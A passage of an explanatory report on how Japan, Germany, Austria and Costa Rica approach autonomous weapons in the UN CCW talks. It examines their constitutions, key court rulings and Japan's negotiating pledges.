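# Pacifist and Postwar-Restrained States on Military AI: Japan, Germany, Austria and Costa Rica

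## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and four restrained states

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an international instrument on them but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

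Japan, Germany, Austria and Costa Rica all take part in these talks. They are restrained states, meaning that their constitutional law limits their armed forces or the use of them. Japan renounced war, Germany confined its forces to defence, Austria declared itself neutral and Costa Rica abolished its army. Yet their governments have asked for different things in Geneva. Constitutional limits and the memory of war may explain what each asks for, but so may its alliances, its size and the firms that make its weapons.

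### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An armed drone is an autonomous weapon if, for example, a soldier sends it towards a stretch of road to hit armoured vehicles and its software chooses which vehicle to strike and when. If a pilot watches the camera feed, picks out a truck and fires, the drone is not autonomous, however much software keeps it in the air. A soldier who sends out an autonomous drone probably does not know what it will strike or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, puts that ignorance at the centre of the problem in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though they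 have not been widely deployed.

Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons. It includes software that sorts satellite images, plans supply runs or proposes targets to an officer, who then decides. Software that proposes targets comes close to being an autonomous weapon, since an officer who approves a proposal every minute may not be deciding much. The Geneva talks cover only weapons, and governments discuss other military uses of AI mainly at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in 2023 and produce non-binding texts.

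UN papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The version that governments agreed in September 2026 excludes a system when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. This would presumably exclude a homing missile that a crew fires at a particular ship.

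### A convention that any party can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its rules are in five protocols, each on a kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is popular with campaigners because governments banned the weapon before armies used it. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the parties have added no new protocol since 2003, when they dealt with unexploded munitions.

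One reason for the long gap is that the parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single objection stops a decision and can also prevent a formal meeting. In 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers, so they held their annual session informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The following year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

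The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted 163 to five to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also open its own treaty talks, as it did before the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

A government that wants rules on autonomous weapons can pursue them in the CCW, where the major military powers take part and any one of them can block a decision, or in a forum where they have no veto but may not take part. A state's insistence on the CCW is therefore hard to interpret, because its diplomats would say much the same thing whether it sincerely wanted those powers included or was content for nothing to happen.

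### From informal talks to a set of elements

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, which began work in 2017. The group's first substantive result was a set of eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but no weapon is prohibited.

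In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch representative called this a carefully crafted formula. Its last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines to work on the same document. The group spent thirty days of formal meetings on this task over three years, mostly on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

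The group adopted the result on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the elements, states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against skewed data and "automation bias", which is trusting a machine's output too readily.

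Much of this applies existing law, and the ICRC had wanted more. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, the ICRC accepted the draft of the time as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That rule, which had appeared in earlier versions of the rolling text, addresses the problem that an object's status can change. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC also urged governments to keep a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably.

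That requirement was dropped on the final day. The United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including human review of targets selected by an AI, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Post relied on documents and three informed people. 谭 (2026), writing for the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds from the same investigation that clauses on predictability, reliability and ethics were also removed, in a closed session with the cameras off, and that each of the two powers had about ten lawyers working on the text. A week later, Austria's delegate gave the account some public support, complaining of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, but without naming any country, according to the session transcript in the United Nations'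 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Some of the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered his officials to rewrite in June 2026. American policy was changing while allies were still deciding how closely to follow it.

### What the review conference decided

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with three rival plans for what the expert group should do next.

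Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had also proposed a protocol, but with 15 days of negotiation a year and a draft in 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding text. Its diplomats argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. They suggested a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031.

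Russia's delegation had said in September that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It blocked the agenda on the conference's first day, and the parties never adopted it.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and reports the closed meetings partly at second hand. Schialer's plan had a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on the screen included a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia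 reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

The official document does not identify who objected. Løvold's version is consistent with JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), which also attributes the failure to opposition from major powers including the United States and Russia.

Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument will set out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to autonomous weapons, and ways to carry them out. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether governments need to codify or develop the law. It must also recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group will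 build on the September elements, which the conference endorsed.

This goes beyond the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. They still have ten days a year, and in 2027 they will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will brief the parties that November, and the report is due in 2028. Since the group adopts its report by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a recommendation for a protocol. The ICRC's proposed bans, on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, remain unsettled.

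A protocol would bind only its members, and both powers could stay out, so why either should bother is less obvious than it looks. Part of the reason may be their partners. If Germany or Japan joined, the protocol would govern forces that expect to fight beside American ones.

### Four states and four explanations

| State | Form of restraint | Alliance status | Armed forces | Arms industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
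| Japan | Renunciation of war | Treaty ally of the United States | Self-Defense Forces, about 220,000 people | Large; export rules long kept it at home |
| Germany | Forces confined to defence, with parliamentary control | NATO member | Bundeswehr, over 180,000 soldiers | Large, and a leading exporter |
| Austria | Permanent neutrality | No military alliance; EU member | Small army with conscripts | Small, but makes military drones |
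| Costa Rica | No standing army | Party to the Rio Treaty, a pan-American defence pact | None; police and coast guard | Practically none |

Japan and Germany rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Austria has no such promise, though EU membership draws it into common defence policy. Costa Rica works with the United States on policing and stopping drug smuggling, which involves none of the shared weapons systems that allied armies need.

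If constitutional law explains the four positions, the states with the strictest constitutional limits should support a treaty most firmly. Costa Rica would be the strongest supporter, followed closely by Japan and then Germany. Austria is harder to place because neutrality restricts alliances and wars more than weapons. One would also expect diplomats to cite their constitutions in Geneva. A weaker but still serious version of this explanation is that constitutional law affects weapons programmes and parliamentary oversight but has hardly any effect on treaty positions. A constitution can limit the purposes for which a state fights without restricting how a weapon finds its target, and a government may want autonomous weapons for defence.

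Memory of war gives a different order. Japan and Germany would be expected to press hardest, because they began wars of conquest, lost them and saw their cities burn. Austria shares some of that past, while Costa Rica's last war was a short civil conflict in 1948. But people can draw different lessons from the same memory. A German politician may conclude that the country must never again fight a war, or that it must never again stand apart from its allies, and the two conclusions lead to different votes. Because memory of war is compatible with either vote, it explains little unless surveys or speeches show which lesson people had drawn beforehand.

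If alliances matter most, Japan and Germany should stay close to the American position, prefer non-binding texts, defend the consensus forum and worry about interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight together. They should also shift when American policy shifts, as it did in 2026. Austria and Costa Rica should feel free to press for a treaty. But alliance members evidently have some room to set their own positions. Belgium belongs to NATO and by most accounts stores American nuclear bombs, as Germany does, yet it co-sponsored the plan for a protocol within a year. Norway, also a NATO member, called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions.

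Differences in size and industry would produce nearly the same positions. Governments with capable armies and firms that supply them have something to lose from a ban. Germany should therefore be the most cautious and Japan next, while Costa Rica gives up nothing by asking for a ban. Brazil is a counterexample because it joined the seven sponsors despite its sizeable arms industry.

With only four states, it is difficult to separate the influence of alliances from that of industry, because Japan and Germany have both. The reasons their diplomats give may help. A government protecting its alliance should talk about American participation and joint operations, while one protecting its firms should talk about narrow definitions and civilian research. Austria offers another check because it has drone makers but no military ally. Japan is probably the most telling case, because its constitution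 and history would make it a leading supporter of a treaty, while its alliance and industry would make it one of the more reluctant states.

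## What the constitutions and courts forbid

None of the four constitutions has a clause on weapons that choose their own targets, so limits have to come from more general rules about war, armies, alliances and the value of life. How far those rules restrain a government depends partly on who can take it to court and whether judges are willing to overrule it.

### Japan and the narrowing of Article 9

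Officials of the American-led occupation drafted Japan's constitution of November 1946. In Article 9, the Japanese people renounce war and "the threat or use of force as means of settling international disputes". The article also bars Japan from maintaining "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential", and denies the state the right of belligerency, meaning the legal powers a state at war can claim. Taken literally, this would rule out any weapon of war, autonomous or not, but Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954.

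Japan's Supreme Court has interpreted Article 9 in depth only once, according to an article from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The case began at Sunagawa, where residents and activists were protesting against a runway extension at an American air base. Some entered the base, and prosecutors charged them with trespass. Their lawyers argued that the American forces were "war potential", which Article 9 forbids. A Tokyo court agreed, but the Supreme Court overturned its decision in December 1959.

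In *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"*, the Supreme Court of Japan defined war potential narrowly as forces that Japan itself commands, so American troops on Japanese soil fall outside the constitution's ban. The judges added that the constitution's pacifism "was never intended to mean defenselessness or nonresistance". They also held that the security treaty with the United States was so political that courts should leave it to the cabinet, the Diet (Japan's parliament) and the voters, unless it was obviously unconstitutional. All fifteen justices accepted that Japan kept a right of self-defence, according to *Article 9 in the Post-Sunakawa World* (2017). But the court did not decide whether Japan could have its own forces for that purpose, and it has never done so since.

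That left the interpretation of Article 9 to the cabinet and its lawyers. Their working rule is that Japan may keep and use the minimum force necessary for self-defence, and that forces within this limit are not war potential. Officials have always said that the limit changes with the international situation and military technology. They have also said that intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers exceed it in any circumstances, because they regard these weapons as useful only for devastating another country. Past governments have held that a small defensive nuclear weapon could fall within the limit, and that policy and treaties keep Japan non-nuclear. The limit therefore concerns a weapon's reach and purpose, not how it finds a target.

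Until 2014 the cabinet's lawyers also held that minimum force excluded collective self-defence, which means defending an ally when nobody has attacked Japan. Prime Minister Abe Shinzō's cabinet dropped that rule on 1 July 2014, and the Diet passed matching laws in September 2015. Japan may now use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers its people's basic rights, if no other means will do and it uses only the minimum force necessary.

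Komura Masahiko, vice president of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), cited the Sunagawa judgment in support of collective self-defence. The defendants' former lawyers objected that the judges had ruled only on American bases, according to *Top court ruling on 'Sunagawa case'* (2015) in Japan Press Weekly, a Communist-linked outlet. The lawyers seem to be right about the judgment's text, which mentions collective self-defence only when describing the UN Charter. But because the judges had deferred to the political branches in 1959, a weak legal argument was enough. Courts have since dismissed citizens' damages suits over the 2015 laws.

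Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wants to make the first amendment to Japan's constitution. The LDP alone won two-thirds of the lower house in the February 2026 election, according to Sakaiya's *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026). An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and then a referendum, but the ruling bloc lacks even a majority in the upper house. Jiji Press's *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (November 2026) describes little progress towards a consensus with the opposition.

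The governing parties also disagree over how to amend Article 9. The LDP would keep it and add a clause that mentions the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the paragraph on war potential and create a national defence force, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP's version would probably change little for autonomous weapons, but its partner's would remove the words on which the minimum-force test depends. Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027, but the parties have made more progress on an emergency clause than on Article 9. Sakaiya points out that voters broadly support the defence build-up but don't share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending.

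### Germany's defensive forces and the Bundestag's veto

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) did not originally provide for an army. Parliament added the necessary clauses in the 1950s, after West Germany joined NATO. Under Article 87a, the armed forces exist for defence, and the government may use them for other purposes only where the Basic Law expressly allows it. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to prepare a war of aggression and bars anyone from making, transporting or marketing weapons of war without the federal government's permission. Article 24 lets Germany join a system of mutual collective security and accept limits on its sovereignty in return.

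For decades most German politicians took Article 87a to mean that their soldiers could not fight outside NATO territory. In 1993 the government approved missions connected with Bosnia and Somalia, and two parties, one of them in the governing coalition, went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)* largely upheld the government's position. It held that a country that joins a collective security system may take on its duties, including military missions, and that an alliance such as NATO can count as such a system. But the government must get approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, normally in advance, for any armed deployment.

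The 1994 ruling let German forces fight much further from home and gave the Bundestag a veto over each mission. Its members usually vote on a mission's area, size and length. They could also forbid the use of autonomous weapons, though the ruling does not require them to consider this.

### Whether the dignity clause bars machines from deciding to kill

Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Parliament can limit the right to life by statute, but not dignity. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine select and kill a person would violate this article, however accurate the machine was. In their view, the machine has only matched a pattern in sensor data and nobody has considered the person as a human being, so the state has treated him as an object.

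The best authority for the argument is a ruling about hijacked airliners. The Bundestag passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man threatened to crash a light aircraft into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. The Act allowed the defence minister to have the air force shoot down a plane that someone was about to use as a weapon. Six people challenged the Act, arguing that as frequent flyers they might be on board such a plane.

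The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down the power to fire on a hijacked plane. The judges held that doing so would treat passengers and crew as "mere objects" in an operation to save others, even if those on board might die within minutes anyway. They called the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding a preposterous fiction, and they rejected the argument that hostages become part of the weapon.

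Two parts of the reasoning do help opponents of autonomous weapons. The judges held that the number of lives saved could not justify the killing, so evidence that machines hit fewer civilians than soldiers do would not settle whether autonomous weapons are permissible. They also gave weight to uncertainty, because pilots and cabin crew had told them that a minister on the ground would be relying largely on guesswork while the situation on board could change in seconds. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know even less about the people it will hit.

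But the ruling protects only people who had no part in the attack. Lepsius, a legal scholar writing in the *German Law Journal*, summarises it as a finding against deliberately killing innocent people. The judges had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or a plane with only attackers on board. In their view, the state respects attackers as persons by holding them responsible for the consequences of their choices.

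An enemy soldier in a tank is more like the hijacker than the passenger, but the comparison is imperfect. A conscript may have had little choice, while the hijacker could turn away at any moment, and the Act required the air force to try warning and diverting him first. A weapon that recognises tanks but not white flags would give the soldier no such chance, but neither does an artillery crew firing at a column twenty kilometres away, and hardly anyone thinks the Basic Law forbids artillery. An argument based on the lack of warning would also rule out many weapons the Bundeswehr already owns.

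The judges also described the shooting-down as a deployment "outside of a state of war". They left open whether people might owe a greater sacrifice when an attack threatened the state itself. The distinction between peace and war matters because IHL permits some attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians, if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. If the 2006 standard applied in war, German forces could not carry out any such attack, whether or not a machine was involved.

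The most damaging reply is that the Act required a human decision in every case, since only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order. The judges struck the law down anyway because they objected to what the state would do to the passengers, and their reasoning did not depend on whether a person or a machine chose the target. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that human judgment may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. That position is coherent but needs a further premise, that being killed without human judgment is degrading in itself, which the judges neither stated nor needed.

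The dignity clause would therefore probably forbid the German state from letting a machine kill people in peacetime if bystanders were likely to die. The 2006 ruling does not support a ban on using such machines against soldiers or military vehicles in war. A German government could appeal to Article 1 in good faith to oppose autonomous weapons, or cite the same judgment in support of buying them.

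### Ramstein and the limits of Germany's duty to protect

A later case tested what Germany owes people an ally kills with German help. In August 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of two Yemeni men. The United States controlled such drones through a satellite relay station at its air base in Ramstein, in western Germany. It had told the German defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and the ministry had raised no objection. The men sued in 2014 to make Germany stop this use of the base. They lost, but partly won on appeal in 2019, when judges ordered the government to make sure that the strikes complied with international law. In 2020 they lost again.

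The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted much of the principle behind it. Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of IHL, even abroad. This mandate becomes a duty that foreigners can enforce if their case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating international law that protects life. In judging that risk, the judges give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if it is defensible.

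Frau and Brunner read the judgment as accepting the connection, because the relay station was central to the strikes. The complaint failed on the question of risk, because the judges found that the American interpretation of the law was defensible and that the strikes stayed within it. The judges also used the IHL standard of "excessive" harm to civilians, which is further evidence that the 2006 rule does not apply in war. DW's *US drone war* (2025) stressed in its headline that the ruling had not absolved Berlin "of all responsibility".

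If the United States controlled autonomous weapons through Ramstein, a victim's family would face the same test. Since no rule of international law bans such weapons as a class, the family would have to show that the weapons were systematically killing people unlawfully. A binding protocol could make this easier to show, though perhaps not against a country that had refused to join it.

The duty has proved still harder to use against arms exports. A man in Gaza, whose wife and infant daughter had died in Israeli attacks, challenged German licences for parts of Israeli tanks. In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court (2026) dismissed his complaint as inadmissible. The judges held that Germany's licensing system already fulfilled its general mandate to protect, so he had no standing to challenge a particular licence. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), Löwenbrück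 and Pucko object that the judges treated the existence of laws as proof that they worked. Both are lawyers at the organisation that supported him and are hardly neutral, but their objection has some force because the judges never examined how officials had applied the rules to the tank parts.

### Austria's neutrality and its European exception

Austria adopted its neutrality law, which has constitutional rank, on 26 October 1955, just after the last occupation troops had left. In it, Austria declares its permanent neutrality and promises to defend it by every means available, never to join a military alliance, and never to allow foreign military bases on its territory. The law does not limit what weapons the Austrian army may have, and the promise to defend neutrality is, if anything, an argument for effective ones.

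Austria once had a rule that would have covered an autonomous munition. The State Treaty of May 1955, which ended the occupation, forbade Austria to possess, build or test "any self-propelled or guided missile", along with nuclear weapons, submarines and long-range guns. The four victorious powers imposed the restriction because Austria had been part of Nazi Germany, and Austria's army came to resent it. In 1990 the government declared the treaty's military clauses obsolete, except for those on weapons of mass destruction, and the four powers accepted this.

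Austria had to adjust again when it joined the European Union in 1995. A clause in the constitution, now Article 23j, allows Austria to take part in the EU's common foreign and security policy. Since 1998 that has included sending combat troops on crisis-management and peacemaking missions. The EU's mutual-defence clause lets neutral members keep their own policies. The usual Austrian view is that neutrality still rules out alliances, foreign bases and fighting in other states' wars, but allows solidarity within the EU.

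Austria's neutrality is enforced mainly by the government and parliament. A parliamentary committee must approve missions abroad, and the courts have rarely had occasion to rule on neutrality. A 1999 constitutional law also prohibits making, storing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons in the country.

### Costa Rica's ban on a standing army

José Figueres, who had just won a civil war, abolished Costa Rica's army in December 1948. Article 12 of the 1949 constitution bans the army as a permanent institution and leaves public order to the police. It still allows Costa Rica to raise military forces for national defence or under an agreement among the countries of the Americas, as long as civilians control them.

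In November 1983, during the war in neighboring Nicaragua, President Luis Alberto Monge proclaimed Costa Rica's "perpetual, active and unarmed" neutrality. A proclamation is weaker than a constitutional clause, but Costa Rica's limits are strict, mainly because of the Constitutional Chamber of its Supreme Court, which dates from 1989 and is unusually easy for ordinary people to bring cases to.

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Costa Rican government declared its support, and the White House put the country on its list of coalition members. Luis Roberto Zamora, a law student, challenged the decision, as did the bar association and the national ombudsman. The government replied that its support was only political and that it had sent no troops. In September 2004 the Constitutional Chamber annulled the declaration as contrary to the constitution, the UN system and international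 law, and ordered the government to have Costa Rica removed from the list.

Zamora went back to court over a 2006 health ministry decree on business permits. The decree listed industries including uranium extraction, nuclear fuel, reactors and arms manufacture. In 2008 the Chamber struck out those entries, holding that people have an enforceable right to peace and that the state may not authorise production for war.

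The 2004 ruling stands out from the Japanese and German ones because the judges annulled a diplomatic position that involved no soldiers, weapons or bases. A Costa Rican government that supported autonomous weapons in Geneva might conceivably have to defend itself before the same Chamber. It is hard to imagine a court in the other three countries hearing such a case.

### One munition under four legal orders

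A crew can use a tube to launch a small propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead. The drone circles over a few square kilometres for up to an hour while its software compares camera images with stored pictures of armoured vehicles. It dives on the first match without anyone approving the strike.

| State | Owning it | Using it | Exporting it | Hosting an ally's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Lawful | In self-defence, or when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival | With government permission | Lawful |
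| Germany | Lawful | In defence, or on an alliance mission that the Bundestag approves | With a government licence | Lawful, unless it creates a serious risk of systematic violations |
| Austria | Lawful | In self-defence, or on approved international missions | With a government licence, rarely to war zones | Unlawful at a foreign base |
| Costa Rica | Probably unlawful in peacetime | Only by forces raised under the exceptions in Article 12 | Unlawful if made there for war | Needs parliament's consent, and may fail even then |

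Owning the munition raises a legal difficulty only in Costa Rica. Its police are allowed what they need to keep order, and an anti-tank weapon would be hard to justify on that basis. But if the country raised a force against an invader, Article 12 would not prevent that force from buying one. In Japan, the munition's short range puts it well inside the minimum-force limit. All four states are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Government lawyers usually carry out these checks in private, and the protocol does not require states to publish the results.

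The constitutions mostly govern when a state may use force, and leave how it fights to IHL. A Japanese crew could launch the munition at vehicles landing on a Japanese island. Before the crew could launch it in support of American forces near Taiwan, the cabinet would have to find that Japan's survival was at stake, and the Diet would have to agree. A German crew could use it to defend Germany, or on a NATO mission with the Bundestag's approval. If someone replaced the stored pictures of vehicles with a profile of armed people, and the Bundeswehr used the munition inside Germany in peacetime, the 2006 ruling would be a serious obstacle.

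Article 9 of Japan's constitution contains no rule on arms exports. Japanese governments banned most of them as policy from the 1960s and 1970s, and the cabinet replaced that ban with looser principles in 2014 without amending the constitution. Germany's constitution does have a rule, in Article 26, but it only requires exporters to get permission. Under the *War Weapons Control Act*, which implements Article 26, no company is entitled to a licence, and the government may refuse one to protect its relations with other countries. A manufacturer can challenge a refusal in court, but after the 2026 decision, people living where the weapons will be used generally cannot challenge an approval. The Act also bans some weapons outright, including nuclear weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but Germany had already accepted those bans internationally. Austria licenses exports under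 an ordinary statute. Costa Rica would be unlikely to have arms exports to regulate, because the 2008 ruling prevents the state from licensing an arms factory.

The four states differ most on hosting foreign weapons. Since Sunagawa, American weapons in Japan have not counted as Japanese war potential. The two governments agreed in 1960 to consult before major changes in American equipment, but Japan's government takes "major changes" to mean nuclear warheads and longer-range missiles. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* record that the Green party challenged the government's consent to American medium-range nuclear missiles and lost. If a government could accept those missiles without breaching the Basic Law, it could probably accept a small drone, though the Ramstein test would now apply. Austria could not let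 a foreign army keep the munition at that army's own base in Austria. Costa Rica's parliament must consent before foreign troops enter the country, and the Chamber's rulings on peace suggest that parliament's consent might not be enough if the troops came to fight.

The law in all four countries depends on who is fighting, where, for what purpose and with whose approval. Every entry in the table would be the same if the munition were an ordinary drone whose pilot picked each target. Autonomy makes a legal difference only in the disputed German case of a machine that kills people in peacetime. Elsewhere, governments address autonomy through policy, such as Japan's pledge not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. A later cabinet can withdraw such a pledge without approval from a court or voters.

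A treaty would be harder to abandon, and each of the four constitutions gives international obligations some force in domestic law. But Austria outlawed anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by ordinary statute before the treaties against them existed, and any of the four parliaments could do the same for autonomous weapons.

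## Japan's record in the negotiations

At an informal meeting in Geneva in April 2016, Japan's delegation said the country had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop". Japanese diplomats have since repeated this pledge in different words, but it remains a statement of intent and rules out fewer weapons than it seems to. They have also argued for narrow rules and seen no need to make them legally binding.

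### The 2019 working paper

The fullest early account of Japan's position is a March 2019 working paper, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions*. Ambassador Takamizawa Nobushige repeated the pledge at the opening of that month's expert session. The Associated Press article *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* reported that people in Japan had been waiting for his comments, and cited the country's advanced technology and the missiles North Korea had fired over it.

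In the 2019 paper, Japan pledged that it had no plan to develop "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". In the next paragraph, it said it intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which it expected to save labour, reduce human error and strike more accurately. It also opposed restrictions on highly automated weapons already in service, arguing that people already controlled them. It gave no examples, but presumably had in mind systems such as the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

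Japan wanted new rules to cover only weapons that were both lethal and fully autonomous. It argued that if the rules also covered non-lethal systems, governments would evade them for the sake of national security. It suggested focusing on weapons "designed to directly kill human beings". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude a drone built to destroy tanks, even though the drone would also kill the crews. Japan also argued that possible use in weapons was not enough reason to limit research into autonomous technology, because such limits could discourage civilian work in industry, medicine and disaster relief.

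In 2019, Japan's diplomats called rules on fully autonomous lethal weapons "intrinsically desirable" but thought a binding instrument too difficult to agree on immediately, because governments had no common understanding of "autonomous", "lethal" or the form that human control should take. They did not reject a treaty, but for the time being they preferred an outcome document, which would leave room for other efforts later. They offered to work with France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration. They also suggested that governments report every year on how they check the legality of new weapons.

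By the next review conference, in December 2021, Japan seemed less patient. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. From 2022 Japan submitted joint papers with the United States and several of its allies.

### Which weapons the pledge leaves open

The current wording of Japan's pledge comes from its May 2024 working paper, which replied to the General Assembly's request for governments' views. In it, the government says it has no intention of developing "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement". A January 2025 briefing by Japan's disarmament delegation gives the pledge in Japanese and keeps the older term "fully autonomous" (完全自律型).

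Japan's pledge covers only weapons that are "completely" autonomous. Japan defines an autonomous weapon much as other governments do, by what it can do after activation. But before activation, people may have chosen the area, the type of target and the time limit, and then ordered the launch. A weapon can therefore meet Japan's definition of an autonomous weapon and still fall outside its pledge.

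The pledge rules out a system in which the Self-Defense Forces put armed drones on an uninhabited island and software determines when an invasion has begun. The drones would launch themselves, search for people who resemble soldiers and attack them. No officer would have ordered the attack or set limits on it, and nobody could call the drones back.

Now suppose an officer sees landing craft approaching, marks out a stretch of sea and launches the drones to spend forty minutes looking for that type of vessel. Japan could develop this system without breaking its pledge. The software still chooses which vessel to hit and when, but the officer has judged that an attack is justified, knows roughly what the drones will hit and answers to a commander for the result.

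Many cases fall between these two. An officer might switch on a line of armed sensors along a beach and leave them running for a month. The sensors do not operate "completely" without human involvement, because the officer switched them on, but the officer cannot know who will walk along the beach weeks later. Japan also asks for "an appropriate level of human judgment", which the sensors might not meet. Its diplomats have not specified what level is appropriate. They wrote in 2024 that it may depend on the weapon, the situation and future technology.

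In 2019 Japan's diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners favour. Their newer phrase is very close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The diplomats explained that control, judgment and supervision can each mean several things, and that governments should first agree on keeping weapons "human-centric". This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Japan replaced one vague phrase with another.

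The pledge has two further gaps. It covers developing weapons but does not mention buying them. Part of the reasoning behind it could also stop applying, because Japan objects that "at least in the present moment" weapons without human involvement have not necessarily become able to comply with IHL, and a future government could decide that they have.

### The draft articles of 2023

In March 2023 Japan, the United States, Australia, Canada, South Korea and Britain proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group, and Poland joined them in May. The United States is a treaty ally of every other sponsor. The draft takes a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest.

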